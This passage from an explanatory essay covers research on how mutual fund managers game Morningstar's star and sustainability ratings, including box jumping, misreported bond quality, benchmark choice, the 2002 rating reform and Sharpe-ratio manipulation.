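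Stars gained by pumping are less likely to last. About 29% of all funds that gain a star lose one the next month, and a month-end spike of one standard deviation raises that share by 3 percentage points. By then the record also includes the fall on the day after the spike, which cancels much of the gain. The fund keeps any money that arrived in the meantime. Kim estimates that an upgrade produced by pumping brings in about 8.5% of the fund's assets in the following month. That is hard to believe, because it is roughly nine times the jump that Reuter and Zitzewitz measured between four and five stars. The estimate probably includes money that funds with good month-ends attract for other reasons.

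The effect looks much larger in the 2019 version, at 144 to 167 basis points annualized. That figure appears to be the one-day gain multiplied by the roughly 250 trading days in a year. But a fund has only twelve month-ends a year, and it gives back part of each gain.

Managers near a cut-off may also delay selling, without buying anything. A study of institutional trades by Gang Hu and colleagues found that prices rose at year-end because institutions held back from selling, not because they bought aggressively. Postponing a sale until the first of the month would produce much the same pattern in a fund's returns and would be much harder to call manipulation. Only the stock-level evidence from the last half hour bears on this, and either heavier buying or lighter selling could explain it.

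In spring 2026, Kim's website listed several awards and conference presentations for the 2020 paper but no journal publication. Other researchers have found related behavior at the thresholds of Morningstar's separate rating of how sustainable funds' holdings are. In *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window-Dressing by Mutual Funds?*, Chen, Chen and You compared the portfolios that funds reported at quarter-end with the returns they earned. The reported portfolios looked more sustainable than the returns implied, and the gap was greater for funds near a rating threshold.

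Managers near a cut-off can also respond in ways that help their investors. When some funds began chasing better sustainability ratings, they sold stocks that rated poorly and pushed their prices too low, according to *Sustainability or Performance Ratings and Managerial Incentives*. Funds that wanted more stars bought these underpriced stocks, especially when they were close to the next cut-off. If the stocks really were underpriced, this buying wasn't gaming, because it improved investors' returns as well as the funds' ratings.

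## How do funds get compared with weaker rivals?

A fund can gain a star without improving its returns if Morningstar moves it to a category where the other funds have done worse. Research on US stock funds suggests that some managers try to get their funds moved into categories with weaker rivals, though most reasons for changing category have nothing to do with stars.

### Why funds drift

Style drift is a change over time in the kind of assets a fund holds. It can happen without any trades, as when the small companies in a fund grow until they are no longer small. A fund that attracts billions of dollars may have to buy larger companies, because it can't put that much into small ones without driving up their prices. A manager who thinks growth stocks have become too expensive may also switch to value stocks, which is the kind of judgment investors pay for.

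Studies disagree about whether drift hurts returns. *Don’t Take Their Word for It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) cites three that found better results among stock funds that strayed from their stated objectives, and two that found better results among those with a consistent style. So drift alone isn't evidence of gaming, but it becomes suspicious when funds move toward categories where they would gain stars and away from those where they would lose them.

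### How a new category changes the stars

If a fund spends ten years in mid-cap growth and then moves to large growth, Morningstar compares its ten years of mid-cap returns with the returns of large-growth funds over the same period.

Suppose a fund has returned 11% a year over three years. The average fund in its category returned 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the fund is in about the top 37% and has three stars for that period. The neighboring category has the same standard deviation but an average of 7%. If Morningstar moves the fund there, it will be in the top 9% and get five stars.

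Morningstar doesn't consider a move between the nine style-box categories drastic enough to suspend a fund's rating, because all nine belong to the same broad asset class. Even a cautious mixed fund that becomes a bond fund may keep its rating. Morningstar reasons that a category change usually doesn't mean the fund's character has changed. That is fair for a fund that was always close to a boundary, but such a fund can also cross the boundary most easily.

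A fund's category depends on three years of holdings, so a manager can't change it in a week. Suppose a large-company fund has averaged 20 on the value-to-growth scale, and funds above 25 count as growth. The manager could raise the average to 25 by holding stocks that score 15 points higher for a year, since 15 × 12/36 = 5, or 30 points higher for six months. A fund that averages 24 would need a much smaller shift.

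### The protection that ended in 2016

From June 2002, Morningstar gave less weight to a fund's history after the fund changed category. According to a 2012 Morningstar fact sheet, this was partly to reduce the incentive for companies to change a fund's style for a better rating.

Morningstar (2009) sets out how the rule worked. The company gave every pair of categories a similarity score between 0 and 1. Neighbors in the style box, such as large blend and large value, scored 0.50, and diagonal neighbors scored 0.25. For each rating period Morningstar averaged the similarity between the fund's current category and the one it had been in each month. It then used these averages, D, to adjust the weights in the overall rating. For a fund with ten years of returns, the weight on the three-year rating was

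$$W_3 = \frac{0.20\,D_3}{0.20\,D_3 + 0.30\,D_5 + 0.50\,D_{10}}$$

The other two weights had the same form. The table applies the formulas to a fund that changes category once.

| Situation | Three-year weight | Five-year weight | Ten-year weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of category | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Neighboring category, first month | 20.3% | 30.1% | 49.7% |
| Neighboring category, after three years | 26.1% | 31.4% | 42.5% |
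| Diagonal category, first month | 20.8% | 30.2% | 49.1% |
| Diagonal category, after three years | 30.9% | 32.4% | 36.7% |

In the first month the weights hardly changed, because the old category filled nearly all of each period and the formula discounted all three periods about equally. The adjustment grew over the next three years, after the fund had already received any money its new stars attracted. The adjustment also didn't affect the separate three-, five- and ten-year ratings, which compared the fund's full record with its current category, as they still do. A fund less than five years old has only a three-year rating, so the rule had no effect on it.

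Morningstar (2016) dropped the adjustment when it simplified its methods worldwide. It listed the similarity scores among the "minor features" it was removing and gave no separate reason. The 2016 document dates the change to ratings for periods ending November 30, 2016, while the 2023 guide gives October 31. Because the rule did so little when a fund changed category, removing it probably changed the incentive only slightly.

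### Box jumping

In *Box Jumping*, Cohen, Kim and So studied how the star ratings of actively managed stock funds changed when the funds moved to a different category. Between 2003 and 2022, about 35% of these funds gained stars in the month of the move and about 15% lost them. The average rating change was close to zero in the five years before the 2002 switch to style-based rating groups, and a gain of about a third of a star in the five years after.

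Before June 2002, Morningstar rated all stock funds together, so changing category couldn't affect a fund's star rating, whatever the manager intended. That makes the earlier figure less informative than it looks, but comparing it with the later one does show that the gains came from the new rivals rather than a sudden improvement in returns.

The gap between 35% and 15% does not prove intent either. Cohen and colleagues find that funds trailing their peers are more likely to jump to a new group. A two-star fund can rise by three stars but fall by only one, so moving many weak funds into almost any new group would tend to produce more upgrades than downgrades.

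The evidence from trading is harder to explain as an accident. When a fund was near the boundary of a category with worse performance, its manager was more likely to buy stocks that would move it into that category. When crossing a boundary would have lowered the fund's star rating, the manager tended to trade back toward the middle of the current category. A manager looking for cheap stocks might also buy from a style that had done badly, but would have no obvious reason to do so more near a boundary.

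Managers were more likely to jump if they had more experience or had gained stars from an earlier jump. Funds with a style in their names, such as "Small Cap Growth", jumped less, and a jump would have made those names misleading. Funds also jumped less when their company already had a fund in the neighboring category, which they would have had to compete with.

The study covered 2,300 funds, according to the trade publication Investment Officer. About 9% changed category each year, but only about a quarter, or slightly fewer, did so at least once between 1997 and 2007, so many of those funds must have moved more than once. Repeated moves could mean that managers had learned that switching works, but a fund on the boundary between two categories would also move back and forth without any attempt to game the ratings.

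### Who gains from a jump?

Cohen and colleagues found no statistical difference between the new money brought in by stars gained through jumping and by other stars, which suggests that investors don't check how a fund got its upgrade. According to Investment Officer, assets grew by an average of 6.7% in the twelve months after a jump, and jumping funds raised their management fees by an average of 5%, which would take a fee of 0.80% to 0.84%.

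Returns fell by 21 basis points a quarter, or 84 a year, after adjustment for market risk. For a $1 billion fund charging 0.80%, the larger size and higher fee together would bring the company about $1 million more a year, while the fund's investors would earn about $8 million less.

Cohen and colleagues think that returns fall because managers leave the kind of stocks they know best. But there could be other reasons. Weak funds are more likely to jump, and weak performance tends to last. The CAPM adjustment also doesn't account for style, so a fund that moves into a style that has been doing badly will look worse if that style keeps doing badly, even if the manager picks stocks as well as before. The 84 basis points may therefore overstate how much the jump itself lowered returns.

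The upgrade disappears in about three years on average, roughly as the formula would predict. The fund starts with an advantage because it earned its past returns in a style that was outperforming its new rivals' style. From then on it holds much the same kind of stocks as they do, so the advantage isn't renewed. After 36 months the old returns have dropped out of the three-year rating, though some remain in the longer-term ratings.

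Other funds can lose stars too. *Box Jumping*, a 2024 MIT thesis by David Sunghyo Kim with the same title as the joint paper, reports that widespread jumping harms them. A fund that jumps into five stars takes a place from one that did not jump, just as a successful incubated fund does.

### Morningstar's objections

Morningstar told Investment Officer that it saw no evidence for the findings. It assigns stars by category, which describes three years of a fund's portfolios, rather than by style box, which describes the latest one. It argued that because of this lag, a manager can't reliably predict whether a change in holdings will lead to a new category or rating. Jeffrey Ptak, who heads its ratings, suggested that a 2002 change in how the company assigned funds to style boxes might explain some of the results.

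The objection about style boxes seems to rest on a misunderstanding. David Kim replied that the study also used the three-year categories, although it calls them style boxes. He added that the pattern continued to 2022, which makes it unlikely that a single change in 2002 explains the results.

Managers can predict the effect of changing categories better than the argument about prediction suggests. A manager who knows the fund's last 30 monthly portfolios already has 30 of the 36 that will make up its average six months from now. Morningstar has also explained how a company can estimate a fund's future stars by calculating the fund's MRAR and ranking it against others in its category. A manager can do the same for a neighboring category. Morningstar's analysts may still reject a move, but a good chance of an extra star may be enough reason to try.

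The two sides also disagree about the facts. Morningstar's analysis found that funds were more likely to lose stars than gain them after a category change, but Investment Officer reports this finding without the numbers or the period it covers. Morningstar may have counted different funds, or followed their ratings for longer than the single month used for the 35% and 15% figures. Until someone reconciles the counts, trading near boundaries is stronger evidence of box jumping than the upgrade figures.

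### Bond funds that look safer than they are

Bond funds can also look better by appearing to take less risk than they do. Rating agencies grade most bonds from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to the grades known as junk. Junk bonds pay more interest because their issuers are more likely to default. Morningstar's style box sorts bond funds into high, medium and low credit quality, using each fund's own report of what share of its portfolio has each grade and what share is unrated.

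Chen and colleagues compared these breakdowns with the bonds the funds held. They matched each bond to its agency ratings and then applied Morningstar's formula to those ratings. At the top of their range of estimates, 31.4% of the funds in the high and medium tiers in 2018 belonged in a riskier tier. Under their main assumptions, after 2016 about 24% of bond funds looked safer than they should have.

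Unrated bonds can greatly affect a fund's average score because the formula treats them like B bonds, which are well into junk. Since August 2010, a AAA bond has scored 0, an AA bond 0.56, a BB bond 17.78, and a B or unrated bond 49.44. Unrated bonds that make up a tenth of a fund add 4.9 points to its average score, but less than 0.1 if the fund reports them as AA.

When Morningstar introduced these scores, the number of misclassified quarterly fund records rose from 9 in 2009 to 307 in 2011. Funds may have begun to shade their reports once the formula gave them a reason to, but the rise could have happened without any change in behavior. The old scores went up in even steps, so a small misstatement rarely moved a fund to another tier, as it could under the new scores.

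### What did misclassified funds gain?

Misclassified funds earned about 3 basis points more a month (0.36 percentage points a year) than other funds in the same category and supposed credit tier. The advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared them with funds that actually held similar bonds. Misclassified funds also had up to 0.38 more stars, charged fees 8 to 11 basis points higher, and were about 12% more likely to take in more money from investors than they withdrew.

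In months when a junk bond index gained more than 1%, these funds beat their official peers by almost 8 basis points, and in months when it lost more than 1%, they trailed by almost 5. A fund made up of the safe bonds it reported shouldn't follow the junk bond market like that.

Managers with less time in the job were more likely to run misclassified funds, unlike the experienced managers who jumped between stock categories. Funds tended to become misclassified after poor returns and to stop after good ones. This timing is consistent with managers deliberately distorting their reports, though struggling managers may simply have bought more unrated bonds.

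### The dispute over bond funds

In its first reply, Morningstar called the charge of misreporting a "leap in logic", according to *Are 30% of bond funds riskier than they appear?* (The Journalist's Resource, 2019). It agreed that the funds' figures differed from its own calculations but attributed the difference to unrated bonds. A borrower with a good credit rating may issue a bond that no agency has rated separately. The fund's manager may reasonably treat that bond as safe, while Morningstar's formula counts it as junk. Morningstar said the findings disappeared once it allowed for this.

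The averages in the paper partly support this explanation. The table combines grades from more than 18,000 quarterly records between 2003 and 2018.

| Grade | Share calculated from holdings | Share reported by funds |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, AA or A | 52.3% | 56.5% |
| BBB | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Junk | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Unrated | 6.5% | 1.7% |

Funds reported slightly more junk than they held. Almost all of the difference comes from unrated bonds, most of which seem to have ended up in the top three grades. The Journalist's Resource also reports that 99% of the misstatements made a fund look safer. This would also be expected under Morningstar's explanation, because the formula treats unrated bonds as B, so any manager who gives them a better grade makes the fund look safer.

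Chen and colleagues answered by removing every fund that held any unrated bonds. They report that their results remained significant and in some cases became larger. If so, unrated bonds can't be the whole explanation. They also found that, among corporate bonds issued between 2010 and 2016, unrated ones with a term of 3.5 to 6 years paid an average of 6.4%, compared with 2.8% for bonds rated BBB or A and 8.1% for junk. Buyers evidently thought the typical unrated bond was risky. Morningstar's form has a line for bonds without a rating, so a fund that reports such a bond as AA has chosen not to use that line.

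Morningstar's second objection is that a bond fund's stars depend on its category, and that the credit tier in the style box isn't used to assign that category. Ptak told PLANADVISER in *Is Bond Fund Misclassification a Serious Problem?* that the two systems are "completely separate". Morningstar asked the researchers for a list of funds in the wrong category. On a conference call in November 2019, they said they couldn't provide one because they had defined misclassification by style box.

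Morningstar is right that a false report about credit quality doesn't get a fund rated against weaker rivals. Chen and colleagues say they compared funds within official categories throughout and still found that misclassified funds had more stars. They argue that the extra stars come from holding riskier bonds, because the rating formula deducts too little for the risk. The same fund would presumably have had the same stars with an honest report. The false report gets the fund labeled as safe, and investors put more money into such a fund than into one with the same stars that looks risky.

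In a second response, Morningstar said it could largely reproduce the researchers' statistical analysis, and it raised more technical objections. In September 2021, after the paper had appeared in the *Journal of Finance*, PLANADVISER still described the dispute as a stalemate. Morningstar said the researchers had declined to share their data and methods, and the researchers replied that they had used Morningstar's own data and published formulas. Two of the advisory firms PLANADVISER interviewed wished the paper had given specific examples.

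On this evidence, many funds reported portfolios that looked safer than the formula would have made them look. It is unknown how many intended to mislead. Morningstar began calculating the breakdowns from actual holdings in 2017, but in March 2020 it was still using the funds' own figures to place them in the style box.

### Choosing a benchmark or a name

A fund's prospectus compares its returns with a benchmark, usually a market index. The benchmark doesn't affect the fund's stars, but the company picks it, so the company can choose a weak rival more directly. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Berk Sensoy, which found that almost a third of the US stock funds it examined named benchmarks that didn't match their actual style. It also found that investors rewarded funds for beating even these benchmarks.

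A mismatch between a fund's holdings and its official benchmark could be an honest mistake or a leftover from an earlier strategy, but it still matters. Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley showed in 2022 that funds whose holdings fitted another index better tended to be riskier than their official benchmark implied. These funds often beat the official benchmark while trailing the index that fitted them better.

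Changes of benchmark, which Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi studied in 2024, give more evidence of intent. Funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high past returns, which made their own past results look better. Funds with high fees and poor performance did this most, and they attracted extra money although they continued to perform badly. As with box jumping, the new comparison also covered earlier years, when the fund had been measured against something else.

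Changing a fund's name is easier still. In 2005 Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Raghavendra Rau reported on funds that changed their names to match a style then in fashion. In the year after the change, these funds took in extra money equal to an average of 28% of their assets, but their performance didn't improve. The extra money was about the same whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name.

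### Rules on names and benchmarks

Since 2001 the SEC has required a US fund whose name suggests a type of investment to keep at least 80% of its assets in that type. The rule didn't originally cover "growth" and "value" because the SEC regarded them as strategies. The SEC extended the rule to such names in 2023, and in March 2025 it postponed the compliance deadlines to June 2026 for large fund groups and December 2026 for smaller ones. The wider rule may make box jumping harder for a fund with "growth" in its name. It won't stop box jumping by funds whose names don't mention a style, and those funds jump more.

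US funds must also show their returns next to those of a broad market index. The SEC tightened the definition of such an index in 2022, so a growth fund can no longer meet the requirement with an index of growth stocks alone. The fund may still add a narrower index of its choice, so the behavior that Mullally and Rossi found is still possible.

China has gone further. In May 2025 its securities regulator called for marked cuts in performance pay for managers whose funds trail their benchmarks by more than 10 percentage points over three years. Such a rule gives managers more reason to want an easy benchmark, so guidelines that took effect in March 2026 require the benchmark to fit the fund's stated strategy and style. Companies must monitor how far the fund strays from its benchmark, and they may not replace the benchmark merely because the fund has a new manager or a poor ranking.

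## What happened when the scoring rule was rewritten?

Morningstar has twice changed what fund managers could gain from a rating in ways researchers could study. In June 2002 it switched from ranking all US stock funds together to ranking them within categories. Growth funds then took less extra risk, and investors no longer crowded into whichever style had just done well. In March 2016 Morningstar introduced a second rating, for the sustainability of a fund's holdings. For about nine months, some managers traded to improve that rating, and then they stopped.

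### Why Morningstar changed the stars

Under the old rule, most large-growth funds got high ratings when large growth companies did well. Shortly before the reform, the average ratings of the best- and worst-rated styles differed by up to two stars, according to *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability*.

After technology stocks crashed in 2000, many managers of large-growth funds complained that their ratings had collapsed for reasons they couldn't control, Morningstar's management told Ben-David and colleagues. "Two years ago, every growth fund looked wonderful," Don Phillips told the New York Times in 2002. "Now, none does."

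Morningstar (2002) gave other reasons when it announced the change on April 22. Investors were buying funds after a hot streak and selling them when things went badly. Many now owned several funds for different roles, so someone who needed a small-value fund wanted to know which small-value funds were good. Morningstar also wanted a high rating to reflect a manager's own results rather than a "tail wind" from one part of the market. ThinkAdvisor's *Morningstar Changes Fund Rating System* (2002) described the aim as steering investors away from the latest "hot" fund.

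The reform raised the number of comparison groups from four to nearly 50. Morningstar had published a separate rating within categories since 1996, so investors could already make the narrower comparison. The reform based the stars on that comparison. Morningstar introduced its current risk adjustment at the same time, but only the new groups can explain why average ratings suddenly became almost equal across styles.

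### Did the old ranking push growth funds into extra risk?

*Tilting at Windmills* argues that the old ranking had long put growth funds at a disadvantage, not just after the crash, because value stocks have historically earned more than growth stocks after adjustment for market risk, a difference known as the value premium. From 1988 until the reform, growth funds averaged 2.98 stars and value funds averaged 3.18. After the reform, the difference was 0.003 stars.

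A growth manager who expects to fall behind with an ordinary growth portfolio has a reason to hold an unusual one. To test whether managers did so, Evans, Kim and Maurer used a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing growth funds before and after 2002 would mix the effect of the reform with everything else that happened to the stock market. They therefore compared the change among growth funds with the change among value funds:

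$$\delta = (G_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{before}}) - (G_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{after}})$$

G and V are the average risk of growth and value funds. If growth funds' risk fell from 6% to 4% while value funds' fell from 4% to 3%, the gap would narrow from 2 points to 1, and δ would be 1. Anything that lowers both groups' risk by the same amount does not affect δ.

The main measure of risk is idiosyncratic volatility, the part of a fund's ups and downs that the three-factor model doesn't explain. It rises when a manager makes unusual bets, but not when the whole market becomes more volatile. The gap in this volatility between growth and value funds was 0.93 percentage points a year wider before the reform than after it, a quarter of the typical fund's 3.72%. A second measure, how far a fund's daily returns strayed from those of the index it most resembled, gave almost the same result.

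The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the reform, which is doubtful. The crash wiped out many of the riskiest growth companies, so growth funds might have become less risky under any rating system. Evans, Kim and Maurer repeated the test on short periods around the reform and got slightly larger estimates, between 1.00 and 1.26 points. That makes a slow trend an unlikely explanation, but it does little to rule out the crash, which falls in or just before the same periods.

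Comparisons between growth funds are more convincing, because the crash affected all of them. The researchers looked for funds that were about to drop a very good or very bad month from their three-year record. These funds' ratings were 48% more likely than others' to change the following month. Apart from its effect on the rating, a return from three years ago gives a manager little reason to change risk today. The estimate was 1.07 points for these funds and 0.78 for the rest. The difference shrank from 0.29 to 0.21 points when the researchers removed whatever funds of the same style had in common each month, but it remained statistically significant.

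Comparing funds by fee structure gave a similar result. The estimate was 1.21 points at fund companies that charge the same percentage however large a fund gets, and 0.55 at those that charge a lower rate on additional assets and so gain less from growth. These comparisons support the claim that managers were responding to the ratings, but part of the 0.93 points could still come from the calmer stocks left after the crash.

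*Tilting at Windmills* interprets the extra risk partly as extra effort. Before the reform, growth funds with flat-rate fees took more risk and trailed comparable value funds by only 0.08 stars, while those with falling rates trailed by 0.36. A pure gamble shouldn't raise the average rating of funds near the middle of the scale, so some managers may have worked harder. But a growth manager could also have caught up by quietly holding more value stocks, which takes no special effort. Better ratings in the same period don't show whether investors gained, because managers were trying to raise the rating itself.

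### How stars changed the prices they measured

Investors followed the stars just as closely after the reform. Ben-David and colleagues estimated that one extra star brought in an additional 0.37% of a fund's assets each month before June 2002 and 0.48% afterward, with past returns held constant. The reform did change which investment styles the highly rated funds were in.

Before the reform, fund ratings affected the returns they were supposed to measure. A good year for small value stocks gave many small-value funds high ratings, so investors put money into those funds. The managers had to spend it on more small value stocks, which raised the stocks' prices and therefore the funds' returns, helping their ratings. In the same way, investors took money out of funds in losing styles, and the funds' selling pushed down the prices of the stocks they held.

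The size of mutual funds made this possible. In the six months before the reform, flows into funds in the top-rated style, as a share of their assets, were about 22 percentage points higher than flows into funds in the bottom-rated style. Mutual funds owned about 23% of the US stock market, so the difference in buying was roughly 5% of the value of the stocks involved (0.22 × 0.23). The returns of the two styles differed by 27 percentage points. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that buying 1% of the shares in a style raised its price by about 5.3%. They attribute the entire difference in returns to the flows, so their estimate may be too high, although other researchers have found effects of similar size for the market as a whole.

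Ranking funds within styles broke the feedback loop, because every style now had its own five-star and one-star funds. Investors still moved money from low-rated funds to high-rated ones, but many of these moves were now between funds that owned similar stocks, so one manager's purchases could offset another's sales.

| Measure | Before June 2002 | After June 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monthly flow for one more star | 0.37% | 0.48% |
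| Monthly flow gap between highest and lowest style | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Monthly return gap between highest and lowest style | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Monthly profit from buying upgraded styles and betting against downgraded ones | 0.96% | 0.01% |

The last row describes a style-momentum strategy. Each month the investor buys the style whose funds' ratings have recently risen most and bets against the style whose ratings have fallen most. The strategy earned about 96 basis points a month before the reform and essentially nothing afterward. The standard error of the pre-reform profit is 44 basis points, so the profit is distinguishable from zero, but its size is quite uncertain.

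Before the reform, the most upgraded style beat the most downgraded one by about 7 percentage points over the following year. It held most of that lead in the second year and lost it in the third, as we would expect if flows had been pushing prices away from what the companies were worth. The effect was also stronger among stocks that mutual funds owned heavily.

An investor who checked the old stars against the next year's returns could have found that they predicted performance, but they did so partly because other investors were following them. *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading* reports that good performance became less persistent among US stock funds after the reform. Persistence did not change significantly among US bond and other non-stock funds, or among funds that invested in foreign stocks, where the new rule shouldn't have had this effect.

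### Could something else have ended the loop?

Because much else happened in American finance around 2002, Ben-David and colleagues looked closely at that year. They used ratings from December 2001 to predict which fund styles the new rule would help or hurt. Small value had the highest ratings and the most to lose, while large growth had the most to gain. In June 2002, the average rating fell by about 0.4 stars for small value funds and rose by about 0.4 stars for large growth funds.

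The styles' returns relative to the average reversed at the same time. In the first half of the year, the style that lost most from the reform beat the average style by 2.6% a month, and in the second half it trailed by 0.5%. The style that gained most from the reform went from trailing by 1.9% to leading by 0.3%.

Hot styles tend to cool anyway, so the researchers repeated the test for every other year in their data and found no similar turn. Changes in trading rules don't fit the date well either. The New York Stock Exchange began quoting prices in decimals in early 2001 and introduced automatic quotes in 2003. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate financial reporting, passed in July 2002, close enough to be a possible explanation. But earlier studies of the law had found much smaller effects on share prices, and these weren't related to style.

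Neither companies' profits nor trading by hedge funds, banks or pension funds shifted suddenly between styles. But the group of investors that includes most mutual funds abruptly stopped moving money from low-rated to high-rated styles, as the explanation based on stars predicts. Traders had at least two months' notice of the reform, but few seem to have acted early, since the pattern in returns lasted until the new ratings took effect.

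The technology crash is again the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the returns of different styles had been unusually far apart during the boom and bust. Leaving out the four years around the reform reduces the estimated fall in the monthly return gap from 2.5 percentage points to 2.1. After the reform, strategies that buy recent winners lost at least 24 basis points a month more than other strategies in the United States. Strategies that buy recent winners in other countries showed no such decline, even though the crash was worldwide.

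This evidence comes from one reform and only nine styles, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the timing, the foreign comparison and the behaviour of other investors make coincidence a poor explanation.

### Money followed the globes

The second case began on March 1, 2016, when Morningstar published sustainability ratings for more than 20,000 funds with over $8 trillion in assets. The research firm Sustainalytics scores companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Morningstar averaged the scores of the stocks each fund held, ranked the fund within its category, and gave out one to five globes in the same proportions as stars.

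*Do Investors Value Sustainability* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) estimates that in their first 11 months the ratings drew $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds, about 4% of those funds' assets, and drove $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds, about 6% of their assets. The company scores and the funds' holdings were already available, so investors were reacting to a simple label rather than to new facts.

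Having two, three or four globes made no detectable difference. Morningstar also showed each fund's exact percentile and underlying score in smaller type, but investors seem to have ignored both. A fund could therefore gain a good deal by moving from just below the top tenth to just inside it, as it could with the fifth star.

It is less clear what these investors wanted. Some may have cared about sustainability itself, but others may have wanted good returns, which the globes were never designed to predict. In an experiment, business students and people recruited online expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns with less risk. Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that funds with higher ratings did better, though 11 months is a short time to judge.

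### Trading for globes, and what it cost

A manager could improve a globe rating much faster than a star rating, because the original globes depended only on what the fund held at the time.

*Sustainability or Performance* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, 2023) followed 1,953 US stock funds from July 2015 to September 2017. Only 30 had a name that suggested a sustainability mandate. The paper focused on "border funds", whose scores were within 2.5% of the cut-off for five globes or for one. From April to December 2016, these funds bought more high-scoring stocks and sold more low-scoring ones than other funds did. They hadn't done so before the launch, and they had stopped by 2017.

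Index funds near the same cut-offs showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that the active managers were trading to influence their ratings. The researchers also found no effect when they included funds near the middle cut-offs, where an extra globe brought in no extra money.

The trades were expensive. Gantchev and colleagues measured how much of each fund's trading consisted of buying high-scoring stocks or selling low-scoring ones, compared with the fund's earlier trading. During those nine months, a one-standard-deviation increase in such trading was associated with annual returns that were 0.75 percentage points lower, or 2.55 points lower for border funds.

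These funds did no worse than usual in their other trades, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the losses well, though weak managers might have turned to sustainability because they had little else to offer. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 improved the prospects of polluting companies, and it may account for part of what the funds lost by selling low-scoring stocks, since the low-scoring stocks they kept did well. But the election isn't the whole explanation, because the high-scoring stocks they already owned and left alone didn't do badly.

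It is still unclear why the new purchases did badly. *Sustainability or Performance Ratings and Fund Managers' Incentives*, an earlier version of the paper, attributed the poor results to buying pressure, which had made sustainable stocks too expensive. The 2023 version allows for a second explanation, that managers chose these stocks for their scores without doing their usual research.

### Why managers gave up on globes

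At first, five globes brought a fund an extra 0.32% of its assets a month, close to Hartzmark and Sussman's figure. But managers who traded to earn globes often didn't get them. Moving from the lower to the upper quarter of funds in this kind of trading raised the chance of an upgrade by only about 2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 9%. Only a tenth of each category can have five globes, and rival managers were buying the same kind of stocks.

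The lost returns also drove investors away. A fund that did an average amount of trading lost new money equal to nearly a third of what five globes would have brought in, whether or not it got the globes. Funds that reached five globes but had returns in the bottom tenth that month lost a further 1.2% of their assets.

Gantchev and colleagues found that the globes had no detectable effect on retail or institutional flows from January 2017 onward. Funds continued to gain and lose globes, and Google searches for the globe rating hadn't declined. Star ratings still affected flows during this period.

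The researchers think investors saw that upgraded funds were performing poorly and stopped seeking out funds with more globes. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise without any learning. An investor who cared about sustainability might have switched to a five-globe fund in 2016 and never checked the rating again, and the researchers accept that some investors may have been this inattentive. In either case, a manager who earned a fifth globe in 2017 got no new money for it.

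Hartzmark and Sussman found that investors valued sustainability, but their data end in January 2017, so the later finding that flows stopped doesn't contradict theirs. They also studied funds of all kinds, while the later finding is based only on US stock funds, few of which were sold as sustainable.

Whether the trading was gaming depends on what the investor wanted. Someone who wanted a portfolio with better ESG scores got one, but with lower returns. For someone who had taken the globes as a sign of good returns, the managers had raised the proxy while lowering the returns that investor wanted.

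### Why one distortion moved and the other faded

Morningstar changed its rating rule in 2002, but investors kept following the stars, so managers still had as much to gain from a better rating. Growth managers lost a reason to take extra risk, but a fund's category now affected its stars, which made it worthwhile to move a fund into a different category, a practice called box jumping.

The new groups also left smaller handicaps in place. *Tilting at Windmills* finds that since the reform, funds holding less than their index in alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks have averaged 3.05 stars, compared with 3.12 for other funds. Those stocks have tended to earn high returns because some investors avoid them. Idiosyncratic volatility was also 0.25 percentage points higher in the funds that held less of them. This gap in volatility appeared only after 2009, the year a well-known study publicized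 the stocks' high returns, which is consistent with managers responding to a disadvantage they had learned about. But funds that avoid such stocks may differ in other ways, and there was no rule change in this case that could separate the causes.

The distortion from the globes faded even though the rule stayed the same. Managers who chased globes gave up returns, which also determine the stars, and the stars moved more investor money. A manager chasing stars faces less of a conflict, because a lucky bet or a move to an easier category doesn't immediately make the fund's record look worse.

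Morningstar later made it harder for funds to improve their globe ratings through short-term trading. In November 2018 it began to count a fund's past holdings as well as its current ones and to rank funds within broader groups. A year later it added a buffer around each cut-off, so that a tiny change in score no longer changed a fund's rating. It also capped a fund at three globes if its portfolio scored badly in absolute terms, regardless of how it compared with its category. Gantchev and colleagues examined fund flows up to September 2020 and found that none of these changes had made investors respond to the globes again.

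## Can a score be made proof against gaming, and does secrecy help?

Morningstar's star formula already resists many of the tricks that let an unskilled manager improve a risk-adjusted return. Fund companies game the ratings anyway, by changing what goes into the formula or by exploiting how Morningstar turns the result into stars. Keeping the formula secret might stop some of this, but economic models suggest secrecy helps only under fairly narrow conditions. Secrecy would also make errors and favoritism harder to detect.

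### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

A manager can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio, its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of those returns, by making returns look steadier. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes several ways to do this. A fund that owns rarely traded assets has some freedom in valuing them and can spread a loss over several months. If its true excess returns alternate between 5% and −3%, their average is 1% and their standard deviation is 4%, so the ratio is 0.25. If it reports 3% and −1% instead, the average is the same but the ratio doubles to 0.5.

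A manager who has had a lucky start can also move the fund into Treasury bills for the rest of the period. The early gain still counts toward the average return, and the later months add almost no volatility.

Selling options can produce an even better ratio. The manager keeps the fund in Treasury bills and sells contracts that pay the buyer if the market falls sharply. Suppose this earns 0.5% above Treasury bills in 98% of months and loses 24.5% in the other 2%. The average excess return is zero. But the fund has a 48% chance (0.98³⁶) of going 36 months without a loss, and if it does, its excess return is positive and never varies, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

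### What a manipulation-proof measure requires

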